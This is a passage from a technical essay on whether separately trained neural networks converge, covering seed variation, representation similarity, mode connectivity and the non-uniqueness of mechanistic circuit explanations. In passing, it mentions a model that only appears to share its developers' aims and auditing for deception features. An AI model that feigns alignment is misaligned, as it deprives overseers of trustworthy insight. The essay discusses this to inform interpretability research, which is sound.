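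This is strong evidence that the bias is real and useful. More than half of the possible lists contain between 47 and 53 mistakes, and only about one in 10²⁵ contains three or fewer, yet the trained networks made about two mistakes on average. The experiments also address the two gaps in singular learning theory described earlier, by measuring which answers take up most of the parameter space in particular networks and by comparing Bayesian learning with actual training. An earlier paper, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), makes a similar comparison for functions of strings of 0s and 1s and discusses possible signs that training sometimes departs from the random choice.

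However, Mingard and colleagues define a function as a network's answers on just 50 or 100 test images, so two networks that agree on those images count as one function even if they disagree on every other image. The method needs such a small test set because hardly any two runs would match exactly on a much larger one. The test images also come from the same source as the training images. If a certain kind of image makes up one in 10,000, a random set of 100 images has a 99% chance of containing none, so the experiment provides almost no information about how the networks treat it. All the tasks had only two classes, and the networks were tiny compared with current AI systems.

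The results are therefore compatible with those for BERT. Its 100 copies also agreed on most ordinary questions and diverged when the sentences changed. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the bias of such networks is too weak to determine which of several equally well-fitting solutions they learn. A bias that rules out nearly all of the 10³⁰ lists can still leave both a rule about shared words and a partial sensitivity to grammar as likely outcomes.

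A strong bias can also favour the wrong function. Suppose the correct rule for the single neuron is "output 1 if both inputs are 1", and the input (1, 1) makes up 1% of cases in actual use. "Always 0" is then right 99% of the time, but wrong whenever (1, 1) occurs. Retraining would probably not expose the error, because 12 of the 13 settings that fit the data make it.

### Making models find different solutions

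Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, constructed an image task in which ordinary retraining misses most of the solutions that fit the training data. Each image consists of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In the training images, all four tiles indicate the same label, so a classifier can succeed by using any one of them. At test time, only one tile indicates the label and the others vary at random. Ordinarily trained networks classified almost perfectly when the handwritten digit was the informative tile, but even the best of eight networks did no better than chance when it was any other tile. The training data allow at least four solutions, but comparing these networks would suggest that there is only one.

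Teney and colleagues looked for the other solutions by training several networks together and penalising them for responding to the same changes in an image. A network can avoid this penalty by relying on a few isolated pixels, which is not useful, so a second penalty kept the networks sensitive to the ways whole images naturally vary. With eight networks and some further training, the best network for each tile reached 99.7% accuracy on digits, 91% on house numbers, 81% on clothes and 67% on vehicles. These figures are close to those of networks trained on images in which only that tile is informative. But the method needed unlabelled images in which the tiles varied independently, which the ordinary networks did not have.

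Teney and colleagues also define the degree of underspecification. They take the largest set of models that all have low error in training and on the ordinary test but give different predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and divide its volume by the volume of all the models the architecture can express. This definition is flawed if taken literally, because it requires any two models in the set to disagree on almost every unfamiliar input. In a task with two possible answers, at least two of any three models must agree on each input, so the set could never contain more than two models.

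They suggest counting how many networks can satisfy the penalties and still fit the data, but leave testing this measure to future work. The count depends on how finely we distinguish between solutions. Four networks were enough to cover the four tiles, and with up to 24, the networks divided the images into smaller features. So we can't infer how many importantly different solutions there are from the count alone.

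The same approach revealed differences in a medical task, recognising tumours in tissue images from hospitals that did not supply the training data. Ordinary training on top of an existing network's features gave 68.4% accuracy on the new hospitals' images. Among 12 networks trained to differ, the best reached 82.5%. The researchers couldn't tell from accuracy on the original hospitals' images which network this was, so they identified it using the correct labels from the new hospitals. They found that labels for 1% of the new images, fewer than a thousand, would have been enough to rank the networks almost perfectly. Choosing a network this way requires knowing in advance which unfamiliar situations will matter.

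### Language models with the same loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its loss is high when it gives the actual next token a low probability. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that even a perfect loss on new text would not determine some of the abilities people care about.

Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers on strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. These strings follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" already breaks the second rule, but a model can still satisfy the first by adding "bb". No such prompt occurs in the training or test data, so the loss doesn't depend on how a model continues it. Ordinarily trained models completed such prompts with equal numbers of a's and b's 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 seeds. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to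 inductive bias, because the loss doesn't reward it. They then trained two further models with additional examples that encouraged or discouraged equal numbers. Both reached the same test loss as the ordinary models but followed the rule at very different rates. This shows that test loss can't distinguish such models, though the difference came from the additional examples and not from the seed.

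Real text is more varied, and almost any prompt has some small chance of occurring, but a very rare prompt hardly affects the average loss. Suppose one text in a million contains a certain kind of question, and one model gives the right answer a probability of 90% while another gives it 1%. The second model's loss on that answer is higher by ln 90, or about 4.5, but its average loss per text is higher by only 0.0000045. Reizinger and colleagues prove a result of this kind for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In a simplified mathematical setting, they show that for any model with this ability, there is another whose predictions are on average as close to the first model's as we like, but which gives the wrong answer after a long series of examples. The proof constructs the second model by swapping the probabilities of the two most likely answers.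 It doesn't show that training would produce such a model, and large language models do learn in context.

Reizinger and colleagues add that even two models that compute the same function may respond differently to fine-tuning if their parameters differ, so a developer who fine-tunes one can't assume that the other would change in the same way.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five training runs with different random seeds at each of several model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It measured how far apart the models' next-token probabilities were at different stages of training. At first the models grew more alike, as they all learned how common each token is. When they began to use the context, they moved apart, even though their loss kept falling. Later the larger models slowly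 became more alike again, while the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

By the end of training, the models largely agreed on common tokens, but their predictions for rare tokens were further apart than before training. This is less worrying than it sounds, because untrained models give every token roughly the same probability and so agree without having learned anything. Still, it shows that additional training can make models better on average without making them agree on uncommon material.

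*PolyPythias* (2025), which introduced the models that Fehlauer and colleagues used, is more reassuring. It covers ten seeds at each of five sizes and reports that language modelling is largely stable between seeds, with some exceptions. Both findings can be true, since overall measures mostly reflect common material. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the general finding is still that models with near-equal accuracy disagree on individual predictions and generalise differently to unfamiliar inputs.

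Fehlauer and colleagues used only 4,662 tokens of English text, and their largest model is tiny compared with current commercial AI systems. The trend with size suggests that larger models may agree more closely on ordinary text. Testing whether they also agree on rare and novel requests is harder, because it would require training a very expensive model several times and comparing the copies on inputs that ordinary tests leave out.

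## Comparisons of the insides of separately trained networks

The retraining experiments compared the outputs of separately trained networks, and other researchers have compared the insides. They compare representations, or look for a change of parameters that lines the two networks up. Comparing the parameters directly isn't useful, because even reordering the neurons, which leaves the outputs unchanged, changes almost every entry. The result matters to anyone who has worked out what one network's activations mean and hopes that the work carries over to a retrained copy. The two skull networks show that it may not, since they produce the same picture from quite different parts.

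### Representations that agree up to a linear map

Language models and most classifiers compute the probabilities of their outputs in the same way. The network turns an input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), and stores another list of M numbers, g(y), for each possible output y. The score of y is the inner product f(x)·g(y), computed like w₁·x in the two-neuron network. The probability of y is exp(f(x)·g(y)) divided by the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all possible outputs y′. In the language models whose last layers Carlini and colleagues extracted, f(x) is the hidden state and each g(y) is a row of the matrix W.

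Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, asked how much the probabilities reveal about f. Suppose a second network, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities as the first for every input. Take any two outputs, A and B. If we divide the probability of A by the probability of B, the sum over all outputs cancels, and the logarithm of what remains is f(x)·(g(A) − g(B)). The two networks agree on this ratio, so

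f(x)·(g(A) − g(B)) = f′(x)·(g′(A) − g′(B)).

M different pairs of outputs give M equations of this kind. Let L be the matrix whose columns are the M differences g(A) − g(B), and L′ the matrix of the corresponding differences in the second network. The equations then become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and if both matrices are invertible,

f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ f′(x).

The matrix multiplying f′(x) depends only on the output vectors, so it is the same for every input. The two representations therefore differ by a single invertible matrix, and Roeder and colleagues call such models linearly identifiable.

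The requirement that L and L′ be invertible is called the diversity condition. Meeting it requires at least M + 1 outputs whose vectors point in enough different directions. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, meets it easily because it has about 50,000 tokens and a hidden state with far fewer dimensions. The digit classifier with 100 neurons in its last hidden layer cannot meet it, because its 10 outputs give at most nine independent differences. At least 91 of the 100 dimensions could therefore vary without affecting any probability.

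Suppose one network represents an input as (s, t) and another represents it as ((s + t)/2, (s − t)/2), so (3, 1) in the first is (2, 1) in the second. If a straight line separates French sentences from English ones in the first network, one also does in the second. But neither of the second network's numbers corresponds to s alone, and the distances between inputs are different. Linear identifiability therefore supports claims about what a linear formula can compute from a representation, but not claims about single neurons.

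Roeder and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to measure how closely trained networks approach this ideal. CCA finds the linear combinations of the numbers in each representation that correlate most strongly. The mean correlation is 1 if one representation is an invertible linear transformation of the other. In a simulated task with 18 classes and a representation of two numbers, the mean correlation rose to its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, to match the upper half of a picture with its lower half. Separately trained networks became more similar with longer training, more data, and wider layers, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 neurons.

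They also compared four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The models' last-layer representations were much more strongly correlated than those at three earlier layers, which the theorem doesn't cover. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover the last layer here either, because the four models give different probabilities and have representations of different lengths.

### When the probabilities are only nearly equal

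Two training runs never produce exactly the same probabilities. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much higher an output's log-probability is under the first model than under the second, averaged over outputs drawn from the first. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that a small KL divergence does not guarantee similar representations. If there are at least M + 1 outputs, there are pairs of models with arbitrarily small divergence whose representations are far from any linear transformation of each other.

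The trouble arises because the derivation above uses the ratios between all the probabilities, including those of outputs that practically never occur. Suppose that for a picture of a truck, one model gives "ship" a probability of one in a million and "horse" one in a billion, and a second model swaps the two probabilities. The disagreement adds less than 0.00001 to the KL divergence, but the logarithm of the ratio of ship to horse is 6.9 in the first model and −6.9 in the second.

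Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can give nearly the same probabilities while having very different representations. In their first model, each input's representation points towards the vector of its right output. The second model has the same output vectors in a different order, and each representation still points towards the right one, so classes that were neighbours may now be far apart. The researchers then lengthen all the output vectors. Both models become almost certain of the right answer, so their probabilities converge, but their representations don't change. In a numerical example, increasing the vectors' length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the models from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between their representations never exceeded 0.001.

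Something similar happened in training. Two image classifiers with representations of only two numbers had almost the same test loss on CIFAR-10, 1.19 and 1.18. One placed trucks between cars and ships, the other placed them between cars and horses, and the mean canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the KL divergence between the two classifiers was not small, at about 1.1. Two numbers also leave very little room to arrange ten classes. On a plane, the classes have to lie around a circle, whereas a representation of several hundred numbers can put trucks next to cars, ships and horses at once.

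Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance between probabilities that does limit how dissimilar the representations can be. It compares the log-probabilities of each output, scaled by how much they vary between inputs, and is at least as large as the worst mismatch, so a rare output counts as much as a common one. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between representations with M dimensions is at most 2Mε, where 0 is perfect similarity. The theorem assumes a slightly stronger form of the diversity condition. It also requires log-probability ratios to vary across inputs and outputs, and certain covariance matrices to be invertible. The bound is loose, and is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for a representation with two dimensions and about 0.0001 for one with 4,096. The distance between the two CIFAR-10 classifiers was about 1.55, which is too large for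 the bound to be informative.

In practice the relation seems stronger than the bound guarantees. On an artificial task, with 20 random seeds for each width, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations. Roeder and colleagues had found the same effect of width, so larger networks may agree more than in the worst case. The theorem still shows that similar test losses don't imply similar insides.

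### Lining up the parameters

A more direct comparison is to check whether two networks have the same parameters after their neurons are suitably reordered. Suppose one network with two neurons computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and another computes −ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x), so both return x. If we average their parameters in the order given, the incoming weights 1 and −1 cancel, as do the outgoing ones, and the averaged network returns 0 for every input. If we first swap the neurons of one network, the two networks have identical parameters, and averaging leaves them unchanged.

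Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, applied this test to real networks. They measured the loss along a straight line from one network's parameters to the other's. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the average of the losses at its two ends. When the barrier is zero, the networks are linearly mode connected. A network with three layers of 512 neurons has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ reorderings, too many to try. Ainsworth and colleagues instead paired neurons with similar activations or similar weights. Matching by weights takes seconds and needs no data. A third, much slower method adjusted the reordering to lower the loss at the midpoint, and worked best.

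For handwritten digits, all three methods brought the barrier to zero. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports a zero barrier between two ResNets, but only when they were much wider than the standard size. On ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67%. The methods failed to connect narrow networks or networks early in training, though the search may have missed a reordering that works. The paper also constructs an artificial pair of good solutions that no reordering connects, so the connections it found depend on the solutions that training tends to reach as well as on the architecture.

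Aligning transformers takes more than reordering. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) also rotated the residual stream, the vector of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. A rotation preserves the vector's length, so it does not affect the transformer's normalisation step, and the neighbouring weights can absorb it. For small image transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the barrier was 1.69 without alignment, 0.45 with only reorderings of the residual stream, and zero with rotations. For two small language models of the GPT-2 type, the corresponding barriers were 4.35, 1.58 and 0.41.

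Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended this to larger models that other groups had already trained. They transformed both networks instead of one, and adjusted the transformations to lower the loss along the line. These are some of their barriers for an image transformer (ViT) and for Pythia, a family of language models:

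| Model | No alignment | Alignment from the weights alone | Alignment adjusted to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 9.89 | 8.17 | 0.86 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

A barrier of 0.23 means that at the worst point on the line, the model typically gives the actual next token a probability about 20% lower than the original models do. The barrier stayed low for Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a language model of similar size. Li and Shen suggest that the training data, the initial parameters or the course of training may explain the difference.

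The middle column of figures somewhat weakens the case for convergence. Matching the weights by similarity alone hardly helped with these models, so almost all of the improvement came from adjusting the transformations to reduce the loss. A rotation of 1,000 numbers has about 500,000 free parameters, which gives such a search plenty of room to find a good path. But none of these transformations changes what either original network computes, and in the smaller models of Theus and colleagues, the adjusted rotation differed only slightly from the one found by matching weights.

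Even a zero barrier doesn't show that two networks compute the same function, because the barrier is calculated from the average loss. In an experiment run for another purpose, Ainsworth and colleagues trained two networks on different mixtures of images from 100 classes. One network got 20% of the examples from the first 50 classes and 80% of those from the rest, and the other got the reverse. After alignment, a merged network had a lower test loss over all the classes than either original. The originals had evidently learned different things, even though there was no high barrier between them.

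### Do vision and language models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much broader claim that networks with different architectures, training data and even kinds of input are coming to represent the world in similar ways, and are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's ideal reality behind appearances. The main evidence is that as vision models and language models grow, the distances they measure between data points become more similar.

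To test this, researchers give photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then compare the two sets of representations. One common measure is the overlap between nearest neighbours. If four of the ten photographs closest to a picture of a harbour in the vision model have captions among the ten closest to the harbour's caption in the language model, the overlap for that picture is 40%. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two models' similarities between all pairs of inputs at once.

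*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of these scores rise with network size even when the networks' representations are unrelated. Suppose two networks represent 1,000 inputs by unrelated random numbers. With 100 numbers per input, the ordinary CKA score is about 0.09, and with 1,000 numbers it is about 0.5. The overlap between ten nearest neighbours would be about 1% in both cases, because chance overlap depends on the number of neighbours and inputs, not on the networks' width. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so a high score by chance is more likely for the deeper networks.

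Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched the photographs, then repeating the whole calculation, including the choice of the best pair of layers. They counted as similarity only the part of a score above what shuffled data usually give. After this correction, most of the convergence measured by CKA and other global scores disappeared. The neighbour overlap between vision and language models remained, but the distances between neighbours did not show the same agreement. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other.

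Their correction has not ended the debate. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the surviving measures differ from the others both in being local and in what they compare, so we can't be sure that locality is what matters. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that alignment still grows with capability in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. It also finds that a vision model and a language model agree substantially less than two models of the same kind do. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what the representations converge to.

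Even the strong form of the hypothesis would imply little about how networks process rare requests, because these similarity scores, like the test loss, are averages over mostly ordinary inputs.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

In small networks, researchers can compare the computations themselves. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, which is like adding hours on a 59-hour clock. The networks learned to place the 59 numbers around circles but used the circles in two ways.

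In the "clock" method, the network adds the angles of the two numbers. It can do this by multiplying their coordinates, since cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, and attention performs the multiplication. In the "pizza" method, the network takes the point midway between the two numbers. If they lie at 20° and 60°, the midpoint lies in the direction of 40°, and doubling that angle gives the right answer, 80°. The method fails when the two numbers are almost opposite each other, because the midpoint is then so close to the centre that its direction is hard to determine. The network compensates by using additional circles, on which the same two numbers are not opposite.

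To tell the methods apart, Zhong and colleagues measured whether a small change in the first number's representation affects the output in the same way as an equal change in the second's. A midpoint depends on both numbers equally, so the pizza method should give a similarity close to 100%. A network with constant attention scored 99.37%, and one with ordinary attention scored 33.36%. When they varied the strength of attention between these extremes, networks tended to switch abruptly from one method to the other.

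Both networks solved the task, so their answers would not have revealed the difference. But they also differed in architecture, which makes this a weaker counterexample to convergence than two runs of the same network would be. It shows that a task and a similar arrangement of the inputs do not determine the algorithm, but not how often changing only the random seed would change the algorithm a large model learns.

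### Different features from the same network

Many researchers try to interpret language models with a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild the activations of one layer as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then look at the inputs that activate each direction and give it a label such as "legal language". The labelled directions are called features.

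Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained such autoencoders several times on the same model and text, changing only the seed. They matched features from different runs by the angle between their directions. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. They found similar instability in three language models and with several types of autoencoder, although an older type was more stable than the one then standard.

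The activations were identical in every run, so this result is evidence about the method of reading them, not about whether separately trained language models differ. The activation (3, 1), for example, can be written as 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) or as 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1), and each sum uses two directions. A large dictionary allows far more such choices. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the activations but not a complete list of what the model uses. An auditor who finds no feature connected with deception in one dictionary therefore can't conclude that the model has none, because a dictionary trained with another seed might have contained one.

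### How the measure affects the answer

The results of these experiments differ partly because their measures ignore different things, and a measure that ignores more differences will show more convergence. CCA ignores every invertible linear change, neighbour overlap ignores exact distances, and the loss barrier ignores any difference that leaves the average loss low. The comparison of autoencoder features ignores little more than their order.

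Two networks can be perfectly similar by one measure and dissimilar by another. Suppose one network represents a cat as (0, 0), a dog as (1, 0) and a car as (0, 0.1), and another uses the same representations with the second coordinate multiplied by 100. An invertible matrix connects the two, so CCA gives a perfect score. But the cat's nearest neighbour is the car in the first network and the dog in the second.

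The opposite can happen too. Suppose each network represents an input by one number:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Lorry | Ship | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Second network | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but the correlation between the two rows is only about 0.5. Roughly the same thing happened to the trucks in Nielsen and colleagues' classifiers, which suggests how neighbour overlap could remain after a correction that removed the global scores.

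*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) treats each measure of similarity as a separate criterion, and argues that the training procedure and the objective determine which criteria separately trained models reliably meet. On this view, the question "do networks converge?" is incomplete until we specify a measure, much as "can we identify the parameters?" is incomplete until we specify which differences to ignore. The right measure depends on the purpose. For example, transferring a linear formula from one network to another requires a linear map between them, and agreement on which inputs are neighbours is not enough.

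### The same representation put to different uses

No measure of similarity between representations captures how the rest of the network uses them. If two networks both represent an input as (s, t), where s reflects an animal's shape and t its colour, every measure above gives a perfect score, even if one network classifies by s and the other by t. The two networks will agree as long as shape and colour go together, but they will disagree on a white crow. The theorem of Roeder and colleagues rules this out by assuming that the two networks give the same probabilities for every input.

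*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical version of this objection. If the same pattern of activity occurs when a network is shown a horse and when it is shown a cow in the dark, does the pattern mean "horse" or "horse or cow in the dark"? Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Finding the same pattern in a second network doesn't solve the problem, since both networks might confuse the same things. The paper calls for a task-based analysis of what a system does with its representations.

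The same gap affects probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers fit to a network's activations. If a probe can detect whether a statement is false, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it to produce its output.

Model stitching comes closer to testing whether one network can use another's representations. An experimenter joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, usually through a simple connecting layer, and checks whether the combination still performs the task. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes this as a rigorous test of whether two representations are functionally interchangeable. But the experimenter normally has to train the connecting layer, and that training may hide a real difference between the representations.

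## Tests of whether a network has one mechanistic explanation

Researchers may find more than one mechanistic explanation of a network even when they know every parameter and can record every activation, as Méloux and colleagues did for a network that computes XOR.

Whether a network has one mechanistic explanation matters because many researchers hope that looking inside a model will reveal what testing its behaviour can't. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that behavioural safety measures are not robust to failures such as a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. Explaining how the model works could help in such a case, but only if the explanation depends more on the model than on the person who produced the explanation.

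### Two ways to look for an explanation

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies for finding a mechanistic explanation. In the first, "where-then-what", the researcher looks for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then works out what the circuit computes. To test a circuit, the researcher disables (ablates) the rest of the network and measures the circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the whole network's.

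The second strategy, "what-then-where", starts with an algorithm and looks for its intermediate steps in the activations. The usual test replaces a step's value on one input with its value on another. Suppose the algorithm for XOR is "at least one, but not both". On (1, 1), "at least one" and "both" are true, so the answer is 0. If we change "both" to false, its value on (0, 0), the algorithm's answer becomes 1. We then run the network on (1, 1), replace the activations that are supposed to store "both" with their values on (0, 0), and check whether the network's answer also becomes 1. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such replacements after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

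Méloux and colleagues applied both strategies to networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their XOR network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, has 18 connections. Each can be kept or cut, which gives 262,144 possible circuits. They found more than one answer at every step: several circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour, several interpretations of a single circuit, several algorithms that matched the activations, and several places where a single algorithm matched them.

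### An XOR network checked by hand

An even smaller network shows how this can happen. It has one hidden layer of four ReLU neurons, named here after the inputs that activate them:

neither = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

both = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

first only = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

second only = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

output = ½ × (1 + first only + second only − neither − both)

Each of the four possible inputs activates exactly one neuron, with a value of 1. The output is 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1). We count any output above ½ as the answer 1.

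There are 16 ways to choose which neurons to keep. We fix each neuron we leave out at its average value over the four inputs, which is ¼. If we keep only "neither" and "both", the outputs for (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, so all four answers are right. If we keep only "first only" and "second only", the outputs are the same. Any three neurons also work, as do all four, which makes seven circuits without error. Only the two pairs are minimal, meaning that we can't remove another neuron without causing an error, and they have no neuron in common. The first pair computes "at least one, but not both", and the second computes "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

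The total number of perfect circuits is not very informative. A fifth neuron with an outgoing weight of zero would double the count from seven to 14 without adding a new way to compute XOR. The two minimal circuits are a more serious problem because they correspond to different algorithms.

The result also depends on how we disable a neuron. If we set the neurons we leave out to zero instead of their average, the output is exactly ½ for any input whose neuron is missing. If the cut-off between the two answers is 0.45, ½ counts as 1, and the only minimal circuit consists of the "neither" and "both" neurons. If the cut-off is 0.55, ½ counts as 0, and the only minimal circuit consists of the "first only" and "second only" neurons. The complete network gives the same answers with both cut-offs, since its outputs are always 0 or 1. Two analysts using different cut-offs could therefore each find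 a unique minimal circuit, but the two circuits would have no neurons in common.

Once we have chosen a circuit, we can still interpret it in several ways. In the second circuit, we can read the "first only" neuron as meaning "the first without the second" when it is active, or "if the first, then the second" when it is silent. The other neuron also has two readings, which makes four combinations. Each combination allows two possible final steps, because the two neurons are never active together on a real input. If we count both neurons as true when active, for example, the final step could be "one or the other or both" or "exactly one of them". This gives eight interpretations. Activating both neurons artificially rules out half of them, because the circuit then outputs 1.25, which fits "one or the other or both" but not "exactly one of them". The remaining four differ only in whether we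 count each neuron's active or silent state as true, which is a convention like the choice of units for a measurement.

Replacing a step's value with its value from another input doesn't decide between the two algorithms either. Each algorithm has two steps, and each step's value can be taken from any of four inputs and used in a run on any of the four, which makes 32 swaps. Each algorithm predicts all 32 results within its own circuit. In the complete network with a cut-off of 0.55, the algorithm that uses "first only" and "second only" predicts 28 results correctly, and the other predicts 26. With a cut-off of 0.45, the scores are reversed.

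Another weakness of the swapping test is that it can find steps in a layer that the layer doesn't compute, if the analyst may use any formula to read them from its neurons. Suppose a layer only copies x₁ and x₂. No neuron in it represents "the first without the second", but the formula x₁ × (1 − x₂) gives exactly that. With such formulas, an analyst can find the steps of almost any XOR algorithm in this layer, even though the formula does the computing. Researchers can avoid this by allowing only single neurons or linear combinations of them, but then they are assuming that networks store intermediate results in this simple form.

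### Stricter tests on a trained network

"Which Circuit is it?", a series of forum posts, examines whether more tests can single out one circuit. It uses a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, trained on XOR. Several sets of neurons gave the right answer for all four inputs. Adding noise to the inputs, or using inputs far outside the normal range such as (0, 10), did not separate the two best candidates. When the experimenters trained the network without noise, the candidates did differ, but one did better on noisy inputs and another on extreme ones.

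The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, compares the candidates by combining activations from two inputs with different answers. Call the input whose answer we want to explain the clean input, and the other the corrupted input. The experimenter can take the circuit's activations from one input and the activations of the rest of the network from the other. This gives four tests:

- Sufficiency: a clean circuit in a corrupted network should restore the clean answer.
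- Necessity: a corrupted circuit in a clean network should destroy it.
- Completeness: the rest of the network should not be able to restore the clean answer without the circuit.
- Independence: corrupting the rest of the network should not destroy the clean answer.

Several circuits got perfect scores on the first two tests, but one set of neurons scored highest on both of the others, so testing what the rest of the network can do was more informative than testing the circuit by itself. However, several choices of connections between these neurons got the same scores, so the tests narrowed the set of explanations but didn't reduce it to one.

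The four tests can't separate the two minimal circuits in our hand-made network. Let (1, 0) be the clean input and (1, 1) the corrupted one. If we give "first only" and "second only" their values from the clean input and the other two neurons their values from the corrupted one, the output is ½, halfway between the two answers. The opposite combination also gives ½. Each circuit contributes exactly half of the difference, so the tie here comes from how the network works, not from a shortcoming of the tests.

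### Analysis choices in a language model

Researchers can't check every possible circuit in a language model, so they use programs that estimate how much each connection matters and keep the most important ones. Their results may therefore depend on the program's settings. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined three published circuits for faithfulness, the degree to which a circuit reproduces the whole model's performance. The circuits' scores depended heavily on details of the method. With a more precise method, two of the three were much less faithful than reported.

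Some of these settings change the task being explained as well as the circuit found. One of the circuits completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a coin to", where the right name is Anna. Miller and colleagues explain that replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the resulting circuit only has to select the right name. Setting the activations to zero removes that information, so the circuit also has to predict that a name comes next. Two analysts who use these two methods may therefore find different circuits and both be right.

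In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how such choices together affect a statement that a company might make to a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document each system's general logic. If a company files an explanation based on a circuit, another competent analyst with the same model and software should arrive at a compatible one.

Mahale used the name task and GPT-2 small, whose connections number 32,491 when counted between its attention heads and other components. He varied seven choices, using only options that other researchers had already implemented:

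- how to score the importance of a connection
- what to put in place of the activations removed
- how to make the altered sentences that some replacements come from
- how to measure a circuit's success
- how well a circuit has to score to be accepted
- how to word the sentences
- which random sample of sentences to use

He set the analysis plan in advance. One scoring method crashed on this task, which left 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of them produced an acceptable circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about where in the model the behaviour mainly takes place (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it is spread.

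Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to a widely distributed circuit in the early layers, and the next (28.5%) attributed it to a sparse circuit in the late layers. Mahale proposes that a company should file a statement only if at least 80%, 90% or 95% of defensible analyses support it, depending on the tolerance that the regulator sets, but no statement came close to even the lowest of these thresholds.

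The table shows how often two analyses would still disagree if the analysts agreed on one thing in advance.

| What the analysts agree on | Different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random sample of sentences | 73.1% |
| Wording of the sentences | 72.3% |
| How to alter sentences | 70.9% |
| Required score | 70.7% |
| Scoring of connections | 70.2% |
| Replacement of activations | 70.1% |
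| Measure of success | 59.4% |
| Number of connections in the circuit | 27.5% |

The last row suggests that the headline figure overstates the disagreement. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and descriptions of circuits that differ so much in size will naturally differ too. Among circuits of equal size, statements differed 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for random sets of connections of the same sizes. So the method does find something about the model, but disagreement in more than a quarter of cases is still too much for an audit.

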